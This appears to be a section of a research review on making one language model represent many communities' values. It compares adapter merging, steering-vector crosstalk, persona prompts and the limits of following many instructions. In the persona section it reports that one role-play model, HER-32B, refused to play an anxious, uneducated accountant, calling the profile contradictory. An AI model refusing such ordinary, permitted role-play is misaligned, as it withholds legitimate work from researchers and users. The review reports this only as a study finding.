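The clearest measurements of how results vary with the number of adapters combined come from image generation. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues combined two to six adapters, each for one element of a picture, such as a character, a material or a kind of lighting. They compared three methods: adding the adapters at full strength, running the model once per adapter and combining the outputs, and their own method, LoRASpace, which averages the adapters within a shared set of directions. The table gives scores from a model that predicts how much people will like an image.

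| Adapters combined | Added at full strength | One run per adapter | LoRASpace (averaged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Conflict between merged weights can't explain the whole decline, because the scores also fell when each adapter had its own run. A picture with six required elements is probably harder to get right however the adapters are combined. The steeper fall in the first column seems to come largely from how strongly the adapters were applied. The shared directions changed the combined weights by less than 1%, and other ways of averaging the adapters did equally well. The main remaining difference between the two methods is that the sum of six adapters is six times as large as their average.

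For language, the same study used 48 adapters for LLaMA-2-7B, each trained on a different task.

| Method | Average task score |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 4.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 45.7 |
| TIES | 48.7 |
| One adapter active at a time | 51.5 |
| Relevant adapters retrieved for each question, outputs combined | 53.6 |
| The adapter trained for the task | 57.5 |

Task arithmetic kept about four fifths of the right adapter's score. Part of that may come from simply answering in the expected format, which the model without adapters probably wasn't doing, given how low it scored. In a community's survey, the variants would all answer in the same format and differ only in which option they chose. A merge that preserved the format but lost those differences could still score well on an ordinary benchmark.

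Merging fewer and broader adapters can also help. Su and colleagues compared merging 256 task adapters with merging ten adapters, each trained on a cluster of similar examples. On ten benchmarks outside the training data, merging the 256 raised the average accuracy of Phi-3, a model with about 3 billion parameters, from 66.6% to 67.2%, while merging the ten raised it to 68.9%. On Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.9% with the 256 and to 64.9% with the ten. The comparison changes both the number of adapters and the grouping of the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of number. Training each adapter on a group of similar communities would reduce conflict within the adapter, but it would also average out the differences between those communities.

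### When a pool of adapters fills a layer

A rank-r adapter uses at most r directions, so a layer of width d has room for d/r such adapters that share no directions. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues tested what happens beyond that point with 196 rank-16 adapters for FLAN-T5-Large, whose layers are 1,024 wide. They scaled the adapters to the same size, stacked them, and counted the directions needed to preserve 99% of their energy (the sum of their squared entries).

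The limit here is 1,024/16 = 64 adapters. Each new adapter added about 11 directions up to the 64th, and about one after that. All 196 together needed 810 directions, or 79% of the width, although their ranks add up to 3,136. In a model with a width of 4,096, the limit would be 256 rank-16 adapters or 4,096 rank-1 adapters.

The result describes the geometry of the weights, and Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues didn't measure whether the later adapters worked worse. Later adapters don't necessarily work worse, because sharing a direction isn't harmful in itself. For an input x, adapter j adds B_jA_jx to the layer's output. If A_jx is zero, the adapter has no effect on that input, even if B_j uses the same directions as every other adapter. A full layer doesn't limit how many adapters a developer can store, but a large number of adapters can't all avoid each other's directions when they are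 active together.

Some of the sharing also reflects similarity between tasks. A sample of 48 of these adapters needed about 30% fewer directions than random adapters with the same internal structure would. The 48 LLaMA-2 adapters, which came from a deliberately varied benchmark, needed about as many as random ones. Adapters for related communities may share directions in the same way, but no one has measured this in a large pool.

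### Why overlap can be harmless

The results in *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) seem to show that overlap does little harm. The team trained 260 task adapters for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For every input, LoGo, their system for choosing adapters, runs the model once with all the adapters attached and measures how strongly each one responds. It then adds the outputs of the 20 strongest, weighted by the strength of the response. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, using the usual score for each kind of task.

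| Kind of task | No adapter | Strongest adapter only | 20 adapters, equal weights | 20 adapters, LoGo weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning | 27.3 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Turning data into text | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Factual questions | 40.4 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Logical inference between sentences | 34.0 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

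Combining 20 adapters was clearly better than using the strongest one on three kinds of task, made no difference on one, and was worse on difficult reasoning. To check for interference, Lee and colleagues compared the outputs of the selected adapters and found that about 16% of pairs had a negative cosine, meaning they pointed in broadly opposite directions. They conclude that destructive interference isn't a dominant effect. About half of all pairs of random directions would have a negative cosine, so the adapters' outputs opposed each other far less often than chance would produce.

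This agreement explains why LoGo is compatible with the LoRASpace result. LoRASpace counts the directions used by a complete pool, whereas LoGo activates fewer than a tenth of its adapters at a time, and most of those push the output the same way. Adapters that share a direction reinforce each other when they have the same sign. The wrong adapters can still lower performance. In a separate test, an adapter trained on school mathematics raised the math score from 3.8% to 14.6%, while adapters for medical questions and story writing lowered it to 2.4% and 1.4%.

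The selected adapters may agree much less when they represent communities. LoGo measures how strongly an adapter responds, but not the direction in which it changes the answer. On a question about divorce, the strongest responses could come from the communities with the firmest views for and against, and the system would then combine the adapters that conflict most.

### Merging two values

Research on merging values began with broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In rewarded soups, a method Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, the developer trains one model for each quality and takes a weighted average of the models' parameters. The coefficients in this average, written λ, add up to 1, and the developer can change them to adjust the balance between the qualities without further training.

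Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, argue that such merges suffer from value interference, in which improving one value makes another worse. They suspect that the weight changes for different values are statistically dependent. Their method, MVA, trains the values one after another and adds a penalty to the loss for value i:

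L_i = L_DPO(θ_i) + α Σ_{j<i} HSIC(θ_i, θ_j).

L_DPO measures how well the model prefers the better of two answers in the training data. HSIC measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear relationships. MVA then drops the requirement that the λs sum to 1 and lets each vary between 0 and 1. It discards a resulting model if another candidate is better on one value and at least as good on all the others.

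The test of the method's two parts used LLaMA2-7B, rank-64 adapters and a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Two small reward models scored the answers.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Merged, λs add up to 1 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Merged, λs free | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Merged with penalty, λs add up to 1 | 1.56 | 0.52 |
| Merged with penalty, λs free (MVA) | 1.66 | 0.61 |

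Freeing the λs helped even without the penalty, so part of the apparent interference arose because each weight change had been acting at reduced strength. The penalty helped more, and each weight change trained with it worked about as well on its own as one trained in the usual way. The size of the gain is uncertain because Xu and colleagues give only one pair of scores per version, although each version can produce a range of balances.

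Their account of the cause is also incomplete. They treat a large product of two values' gradients as a sign of interference, although only a negative product indicates conflict. Statistical independence doesn't remove a real disagreement either. If a user asks how to pick a lock, a model can explain it or refuse, but no set of weights will let it do both. The penalty can remove losses from clumsy merging, but the model still has to choose between conflicting values. The experiments covered pairs of values, both general qualities of an assistant, with a supplementary test of three. Two communities that give opposite answers to the same question would be a harder case.

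### How many steering vectors can be active

Steering vectors are easier to combine than adapters, because the developer only has to add them to the activations:

h′ = h + Σ α_i v_i.

How much they disturb each other depends on the angles between them. Suppose k vectors have length 1 and are active at the same strength α. The amount of v₁ in their sum is then

α(1 + c₁₂ + c₁₃ + … + c₁ₖ),

where c₁ⱼ is the cosine between v₁ and v_j. Everything after the 1 is crosstalk, the part of the effect along v₁ that comes from other vectors.

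The cosine between two random directions in a d-dimensional space averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions. Because random cosines partly cancel when added, the crosstalk from k − 1 other vectors grows only with the square root of their number, to about √(k − 1)/64.

| Vectors active at once | Typical crosstalk, as a share of a vector's own strength |
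|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 |

Only active vectors are added to the sum, so the number active matters far more than the number stored. A 4,096-dimensional space can have at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Among a million random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of only about 0.11. Neural networks seem to use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

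The total size of the intervention may set a tighter limit than crosstalk. A hundred perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector ten times as long as one of them, which could push the activations outside the range the model can handle. If the developer scales the sum back to the length of one vector, each vector acts at a tenth of its strength.

### Why value directions are not random

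Values are related in meaning, so their directions are unlikely to be random. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbours such as achievement and power are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. If a model's directions had the same structure, the cosines between them would be far larger than 1/64.

In an idealised version, ten value directions lie in a plane at equal steps of 36 degrees, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.81. If a developer activates two neighbours at strength 1, each ends up at strength 1.81, and the variant may become a caricature. Values four steps apart, such as achievement and tradition, have a cosine of −0.81, so activating both leaves each at 0.19. Exact opposites, such as achievement and benevolence, cancel completely, so the model would answer a person who cares deeply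 about both in the same way as one who cares about neither. Activating all ten equally would also have no effect.

A developer who knows the angles between the vectors can correct for them by changing the strengths. If two unit vectors have cosine c, scaling both by α = 1/(1 + c) gives their sum a component of 1 along each. When c = −0.81, α is about 5.3, which also magnifies any error in the estimated vectors. No choice of strengths works if the vectors point in exactly opposite directions.

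Real value directions surely differ from each other in more than two dimensions, so their cosines should be smaller than in this model. But even small cosines add up when they have the same sign. If 99 other vectors each had a cosine of 0.1 with v₁, the crosstalk would be 9.9 times v₁'s own strength, compared with 0.16 times for random directions. Community vectors may have the same problem, since many communities share a religion, a region or a political outlook. Measuring the angles between these vectors would show how far the random estimate can be trusted.

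### Steering several values in practice

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses several value vectors for each question but largely avoids crosstalk by applying them separately. It has vectors for 31 values, including Schwartz's ten, six dimensions of national culture, seven moral theories, and concepts such as honour and karma. A classifier picks the six values most relevant to the question. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters then writes one comment for each value, steered by that value's vector, and a second model writes the final answer from these comments. The design resembles Modular Pluralism, with steering vectors in place of the six community models.

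On VITAL's health questions, where Modular Pluralism had done poorly, Zheng and colleagues measured what share of the relevant values the final answer covered. With LLaMA2-7B as the second model, coverage was 20.8% without the comments, 15.4% with Modular Pluralism and 35.9% with VISPA. With ChatGPT, it rose from 26.7% to 39.1%. On both Qwen2.5 models, however, a method using persona prompts did better than VISPA, with 44.3% against 36.5% on the smaller model.

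Choosing relevant values mattered most when the model had to reproduce how opinion was divided. Selecting six of the 31 values, instead of always using Schwartz's ten, reduced the distance from the human answers on all six models tested, for example from 0.257 to 0.183 on LLaMA2-7B. Selection improved coverage on four models and slightly reduced it on two. An irrelevant comment does little harm to a summary of views, but it distorts a percentage that counts every comment.

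Because each comment has its own vector, these results don't show what happens when six vectors act on the same text. Zheng and colleagues show that the descriptions of their values cover distinct areas of meaning, but the steering vectors could still be far from perpendicular. Separate comments also take more computation than one steered answer, and the second model determines how they are reconciled. For the nurse in Manila, VISPA could produce a comment from each relevant value, but the weight of each in the final advice would depend on the second model.

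VALUEFLOW provides a suitable standard for vectors that do act together. Kim and colleagues ask for each value at a specified strength, so crosstalk would appear as values stronger or weaker than requested. A researcher could set benevolence to a fixed strength, measure how strongly the answers express it, and then add achievement, tradition and other values one at a time. Any change in the measured benevolence would be crosstalk. The test would need many answers per setting because automatic ratings of value strength are error-prone.

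## Configurations given in a prompt

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so one community's prompt can't damage another community's variant, and a developer can store as many prompts as she likes. A prompt can also describe the nurse in Manila as a whole person, without combining separate configurations for her faith, profession and country. It is uncertain whether different prompts produce different behaviour. Two studies from 2026 report that personas produce only a narrow range of behaviour, while a study of more than a thousand real people found that detailed prompts made a model's answers more accurate and more varied.

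### Measuring the variety of 1,144 personas

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model preserves the variety of a large set of invented people. They listed 26 attributes, including age, country, religion, political views, income, hobbies and personality, and drew 2,000 random combinations. After removing impossible ones, such as a five-year-old accountant, they had 1,144 personas. Each prompt listed all of a persona's attributes. The model then answered in character as it filled in a 44-statement personality questionnaire, rated 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself.

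Xiao and colleagues ran eight models, most of them with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Four are general assistants from the Llama and Qwen families, and four had further training for role play. They also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 Americans. Each set of 44 answers is a point in 44-dimensional space, so the personas form one cloud of points and the people form another. The researchers used three measures to compare the clouds.

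Coverage is the share of people who have a persona nearby. Let r_k(x) be the distance from person x to the k-th nearest other person, and d(x) the distance from x to the nearest persona. With N people,

Cov = (1/N) Σ 1[d(x) ≤ r_k(x)],

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The people themselves score 1.00 by construction.

Uniformity shows whether the personas form clumps. Take m random points z in the region that the personas occupy, and m randomly chosen personas p. With d again the distance to the nearest (other) persona,

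H = Σ d(z) / (Σ d(z) + Σ d(p)).

If the personas form tight clumps, a random point is usually far from all of them, but each persona is close to another, so H approaches 1. Personas scattered at random give an H of about 0.5.

Complexity estimates in how many independent ways neighbouring points differ. If r_l is the distance from a point to its l-th nearest neighbour,

LID = −[ (1/(k−1)) Σ ln(r_l / r_k) ]⁻¹,

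with the sum running from l = 1 to k − 1. The formula uses the fact that volume grows faster with distance in more dimensions. With a complexity of 5, about one neighbour in 32 lies within half the distance of the furthest one. With the human value of 14.4, fewer than one in 20,000 does.

The table gives the questionnaire results. Its last two columns cover the personality traits, each of which Xiao and colleagues set to low, neutral or high in the prompt. The match is the rank correlation between the assigned level and the persona's score, and the gap is the difference between the high and low personas' scores in standard deviations.

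| | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
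| HER-32B (role play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Seven models had about half the human complexity or less. MiniMax-M2-Her exceeded the human level, but its personas mostly gave combinations of answers that people don't give and followed the prompt poorly. Random answering also produces high complexity, so complexity means little without coverage.

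Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 personas from each model, five times for each size. Coverage and complexity rose slowly as the samples grew but stayed far below human levels.

### Exaggerated traits and missing detail

The five models that matched the assigned traits best, with correlations above 0.9, separated high from low personas by at least 7.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with personality research, where groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations and a difference of 2 counts as huge. That comparison is too strict because it uses groups such as men and women, who weren't selected for having a trait. If we sort a normally distributed population into thirds by a trait, the averages of the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 times the standard deviation within each third. By this standard, Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B separated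 the personas by about the right amount, while the five best-matching models still exaggerated the difference.

In the terms used here, most of the personas are caricatures rather than collapsed on the traits that the prompt names, because the separation between them on those traits is too large. The models lose the variation that the prompt leaves open, such as the differences between two very sociable people.

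The design of the prompts accounts for some of that loss. Five traits with three levels each give 243 personality profiles, or one for every four or five personas. A model that relied on these labels to answer a personality questionnaire would produce clustered answers however well it could simulate people. People also don't answer identically twice, and this noise raises the complexity of the human data. The personas were random combinations of attributes from many countries, so even perfect simulations of them needn't resemble a sample of Americans. The low complexity therefore shows that labels don't recreate the detail of real people, but not how much of that detail a better prompt would restore.

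The self-introductions give some idea of which attributes the models used. Averaged over the eight models, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 57% mentioned politics, 30% age and 23% social class. These figures come from a keyword search, which missed indirect signs of class, such as a neighbourhood or a job. Some prompts failed altogether. HER-32B refused to play an anxious, disagreeable accountant with no education, on the grounds that the profile contradicted itself.

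Further training for role play reduced the variety instead of restoring it. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on characters from literature to make CoSER-Llama-8B lowered its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and 84% of the new model's questionnaire answers were the neutral middle option. For Qwen3-32B, similar fine-tuning lowered coverage from 0.64 to 0.56, and adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.38. All the starting models had already been through post-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether ordinary post-training has the same effect.

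### The moral dilemmas

On the 131 dilemmas, the persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings. With four political labels and 1,144 personas, ideology would explain about 0.26% on average even if the ratings were unrelated to politics, so for most of the models the label had no detectable effect.

This looks like complete collapse between political groups, but the task may have caused it. The prompt told the model to speak entirely from the persona's perspective, then asked it to judge the case as an impartial observer. The model had to decide whether the person telling the story or the others involved were in the wrong, and real conservatives and liberals may largely agree about such cases. Xiao and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with, so nobody knows how large the political difference should have been.

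When Qwen3-4B played the 1,144 personas, it gave the same rating for all of them on 17 of the dilemmas. That many people with different religions, ages and incomes would be very unlikely to agree on a five-point scale for even one dilemma. CoSER-Llama-8B, by contrast, hardly varied on the questionnaire but used the widest range of moral ratings of any model. How well a model separates personas on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how well it separates them on another.

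### Do richer descriptions bring personas closer together?

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, studied the effect of adding attributes to a persona prompt. Their simplest personas had only an age and a gender. They then added education, decision style (analytical or risk-seeking, for example) and background, using a ready-made paragraph for each. Each model answered 72 questions in character about advertising, websites and personal outlook. For each persona, the researchers averaged the model's last-layer activations over all the answers to get one vector, then measured the distances between these vectors.

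In the post-trained version of Qwen-72B, the average distance fell by 59%, from 14.38 with two attributes to 5.90 with five. These figures appear in the paper's text and results table, but a figure caption gives 9.79 for the same five attributes and 5.41 for a further level, and neither is in the table. In the other two post-trained models, the distance fell by 54% and 55%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this persona manifold collapse and conclude that attributes interfere with each other inside the model.

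Simple averaging could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose each attribute contributes an independent vector of the same size, and the activations reflect the average of these vectors. The distance between two personas with k attributes is then proportional to 1/√k, so it shrinks as attributes are added, even though every attribute still has an effect. The table compares this prediction with the measured distances for Qwen-72B.

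| Attributes in the prompt | Averaging alone | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 100% | 9.13 (100%) | 14.38 (100%) |
| Education added | 82% | 7.13 (78%) | 7.55 (53%) |
| Decision style added | 71% | 6.89 (76%) | 6.33 (44%) |
| Background added | 63% | 5.97 (65%) | 5.90 (41%) |

Before post-training, averaging alone predicts the decline almost exactly. After post-training, adding education to the prompt produces an additional decline, and the other two post-trained models show a similar one. The declines at later steps are about as large as averaging predicts, or smaller.

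Shared text may explain the fall when education is added. In the published examples, the paragraphs for a bachelor's degree, a master's degree and a doctorate all describe someone who is analytical and reasons carefully, so adding them gives very different people a similar way of thinking. The paragraphs for men and women are also nearly identical except for the words for gender.

Averaging over 72 sets of answers is less likely to be the cause, because the researchers averaged at every level. It could still matter if richer prompts led to longer answers, since an average over more words has less random variation. The paper doesn't report the distance between two runs of the same persona, which would show how much of each figure is noise.

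Bhattacharyya and colleagues did test two other explanations, the wording of the prompts and their length. Rewording the prompts hardly changed the distances. Versions with the same attributes but different lengths, from 12 to 2,050 tokens, gave distances from 9.9 to 15.4, with no trend, so the model probably isn't just losing track of long prompts. But lengthening every paragraph leaves each attribute's share of the description about the same, so the length test doesn't rule out averaging.

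They also conclude that post-training makes the collapse worse, but the table suggests otherwise, because post-training increased the distance between the simplest personas and left the richest ones about as far apart as before. Distances between activations are also only indirect evidence about answers, as Robbani's results for Mistral-7B showed.

### Comparing the personas with human disagreement

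To test behaviour, Bhattacharyya and colleagues took pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly in human data and checked whether the personas for those groups also disagreed. They used political opinions, moral choices about whom to spare in self-driving car and trolley dilemmas, and ratings of websites' attractiveness. If the models preserved the pattern of disagreement, the distances between groups in the human data would correlate strongly with the distances between their personas.

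They did not. Across six versions of open models, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.30 for political opinions and from −0.30 to 0.09 for moral choices. For websites, the correlation was −0.37 for GPT-4o and between −0.13 and 0.10 for three open models. One political correlation may be a copying error, because the table gives −0.2646 for the 90-billion-parameter LLaMA model both before and after post-training.

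Low correlations mean that the models got the pattern of disagreement between groups wrong, but the groups' simulated answers were not necessarily too similar. A model could exaggerate the distance between every pair of groups and still have a correlation of zero. The choice of pairs probably lowered the correlations too. All the pairs disagreed strongly, so the human distances varied less than they would in a random selection. Groups defined by up to four attributes can also be small, and ranking pairs by measured disagreement favours those whose samples differed by chance. The separation ratio, calculated for a broader set of pairs, would have shown whether the models flattened the differences between groups.

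Simple personas did better than detailed ones in a test of predicting whether marketing emails and companies' posts would get high or low engagement. Each prediction was the average of answers from a group of personas. Personas with only an age and a gender were right 70.0% of the time for emails and about 62% for posts, while detailed customer profiles, written by GPT-5.2 with web search, were right 58.6% of the time for emails and about 53% for posts.

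However, nobody checked whether the personas answered as the people they described would. The personas were meant to predict the reaction of a whole audience, and a mixture of ages and genders may resemble that audience better than a set of ideal customers does. A persona for a gallery owner who collects jewellery could answer exactly as that person would and still predict poorly how many people will like a post.

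### Interviews with a thousand real people

A fairer test of rich prompts is to describe real people and compare the model's answers with theirs. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI system spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a personality questionnaire, five economic games with real money and five experiments. They repeated everything except the interview two weeks later so that the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were.

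The researchers have since revised the study and repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. For each participant, they put one kind of information into the prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. When the prompt contained survey answers, they removed the questions they were testing. The table gives the share of matching answers on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
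|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question, with no model | 59.3% |
| Paragraph that the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same participants two weeks later | 79.5% |

Prompting the model with a demographic profile was hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. With these prompts, the model's answers matched those of a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61% of the time. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, the model matched the simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time, so it did use the information about the individual.

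The best-known result of the original version is that agents built from interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Later work still cites this figure, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadians judge their government's AI strategy. The revised figure for interviews is 87% (69.4/79.5), which is less impressive than it sounds because always choosing the most common answer scores 75%. A stricter measure counts only the improvement over that baseline. Agents built from both interviews and survey answers gained 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the baseline and the participants' own consistency, or about two thirds.

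Richer prompts also reduced the flattening and the stereotyping, though they removed neither.

| | Demographics | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of an attitude with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between liberals and conservatives, which is proportional to the correlation with ideology times the spread of the answers. For demographic prompts the gap is (0.57 × 0.70)/0.26, or 1.5 times the human gap, and for the richer prompts it is about 1.3 times. Demographic prompts therefore exaggerated the difference between liberals and conservatives, even though they made individuals too similar overall.

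Xiao and colleagues found almost no effect of politics, probably because their questions were different from the General Social Survey's. The survey asks directly about matters such as religion, family and confidence in institutions. A political label makes those answers easy to guess, but it doesn't do the same for an impartial verdict on a private dispute.

### Why rich prompts helped in one study and not in others

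Information about a person improves an answer only if it bears on the question. Park and colleagues found that the interview transcript contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews contained little that was useful for the economic games and did not improve predictions there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

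The attributes that Xiao et al. and Bhattacharyya et al. added were mostly generic. For example, a paragraph about how a doctorate encourages critical thinking contains almost nothing that a model couldn't guess from the word "doctorate". Bhattacharyya et al. confirmed this by adding 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of elaboration to ten personas. The personas that had agreed well with human moral judgments still did, and those that had agreed poorly did not improve.

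Prompt length can't explain the difference in results. The average transcript had 6,491 words, or very roughly 8,700 tokens, about four times the longest prompt that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried. The person's way of speaking also matters little. Bullet-point summaries that removed it scored 68.7%, compared with 69.4% for the full transcripts. Even after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy was 67.1%.

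Model size explains only part of the difference. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, is smaller than the largest model that Xiao and colleagues tested, but it reached 69.0% with interviews and survey answers. Fine-tuning it on other participants' answers to the same questions raised this to 75.2% and further reduced most of the distortions. The same training with only demographics in the prompt gave 62.2%. Fine-tuning on personas can therefore make a simulated population more or less varied. The models in *The Chameleon's Limit* learned to play roles from literary characters, while Qwen learned from data that connected details of participants' lives to their actual answers.

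The study was limited to Americans interviewed in English, and several of its researchers have since founded, or hold shares in, companies that simulate human behaviour.

Other groups have begun to apply similar methods elsewhere. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares demographic prompts with prompts that include survey answers, for attitudes towards retirement. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its model scored 84.3% on predicting the direction of differences between groups in 400 cases. The cases came from survey series the model had seen in training, and an answer that didn't move counted as half right. Getting the direction right is a weaker result than separation, because a variant can lean the correct way by a tiny amount.

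### From one person to a community

An interview describes one person, but representing a community requires a distribution of answers. A developer can put several members' interviews in one prompt, up to the amount of text the model can use. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how well models recalled facts from prompts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens and found recall close to perfect up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is enough for 7 to 14 interviews. If a community is evenly divided on a question, a random sample of 14 members misses the true split by about 11 percentage points on average, so the developer would have to choose the members carefully or add survey results.

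The developer can also run one prompt per member and pool the answers. With a thousand members, the sampling error is small, but any errors the model makes for every member remain. Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still produce a population with too little variety. Pooling also takes a thousand runs per question and produces a distribution of opinions, so a person or another model still has to turn the pooled answers into a single reply for a user who asks for advice.

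### Do the newest models keep personas apart?

Xiao and colleagues tested no general-purpose GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the answers of only one proprietary model, GPT-4o, with human disagreement, and did so only for websites. The best evidence on a frontier model of 2026 therefore comes from Park and colleagues' work with Claude Opus 5.5. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon.

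Better models may not separate personas better. Within the Qwen3 family, the gap between high and low personas was 4.2 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.7 in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger one exaggerated more. Switching off the larger model's step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap only slightly, to 12.2. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a much older model than Opus 5.5, flattened the spread of answers very little when given only demographics. Opus 5.5 was better at using interviews but flattened the spread more without them.

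### How many principles can a prompt contain?

A developer may prefer to write down a community's values as a list of principles, as some companies do for their own assistants. Such a list works only if the model can follow many instructions at once. Researchers have measured this ability mostly with rules that a program can check.

In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when there were 500. Some reasoning models included almost all the words up to a certain number and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily or began to fail early. When 150 to 200 words were required, the models failed to include those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning. A value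 that a developer adds last may therefore have less influence than one added first.

In his own experiment, Kutomanov told GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to replace certain words with others in a meaningless text. The model could handle at most about 37 or 38 replacement rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. If a text used each of 38 rules once and the errors were independent, the model would get every replacement right only about 14% of the time (0.95³⁸).

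In an experiment that hasn't been peer reviewed, Eliav tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. The prompts contained 10 to 160 rules about length, wording and layout. Once a prompt had 80 rules, no model produced a single response that followed all of them, whether the rules appeared as a list, a table or prose. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its responses, so this result doesn't show that the models ignored most of the rules.

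These limits restrict how detailed each configuration can be, but not how many configurations the model can hold, because every request can carry a different list. They become a problem for a community whose values take 200 principles to express. If the model fails to apply some of those principles, it gives its default answers on those points, and two communities that differ only on those principles get the same variant.

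A long value specification may be easier to follow than a long list of word rules, because most principles don't apply to most questions. Advice about a loan may involve a rule against charging interest but not one about burial. The number of rules in use at once does seem to matter, since GPT-4o mini's limit fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. A developer could reduce that number by selecting the relevant principles for each question before the model answers, much as VISPA selected six values out of 31. But this selection can be wrong, just as a router can pick the wrong adapter.

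In other ways, values are harder than word rules. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, studied prompts with up to ten instructions and found that tension between instructions was an important reason why models followed fewer of them as the number grew. Respect for parents and freedom to choose a spouse often conflict, while word replacements don't. If a developer combines a Catholic list and a nursing list for the nurse in Manila, the prompt will have more principles and probably more conflicts. Either could lower the model's compliance with the Catholic list, which would be interference even though the weights haven't changed.

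Some principles are also harder to follow than others, as is true of simple rules. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always added a title when that was the only instruction, but met a character-count requirement only 62% of the time. Compliance with a value is also harder to check than compliance with a simple rule. According to Kutomanov, the same study found that a model acting as judge accepted 65.7% of the responses to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the rules accepted 21.3%. Researchers who test a value specification with a judging model may therefore overestimate how many of its principles the variant follows.

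Most of these tests used a single reply. SEQUOR, a benchmark that Kutomanov also reviews, tests whether models keep following instructions through 50-turn conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one instruction and by more than 38% with several. A variant that follows a community's principles in its first answer can stop following many of them by the end of a long conversation.

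## The pull of the model's default character

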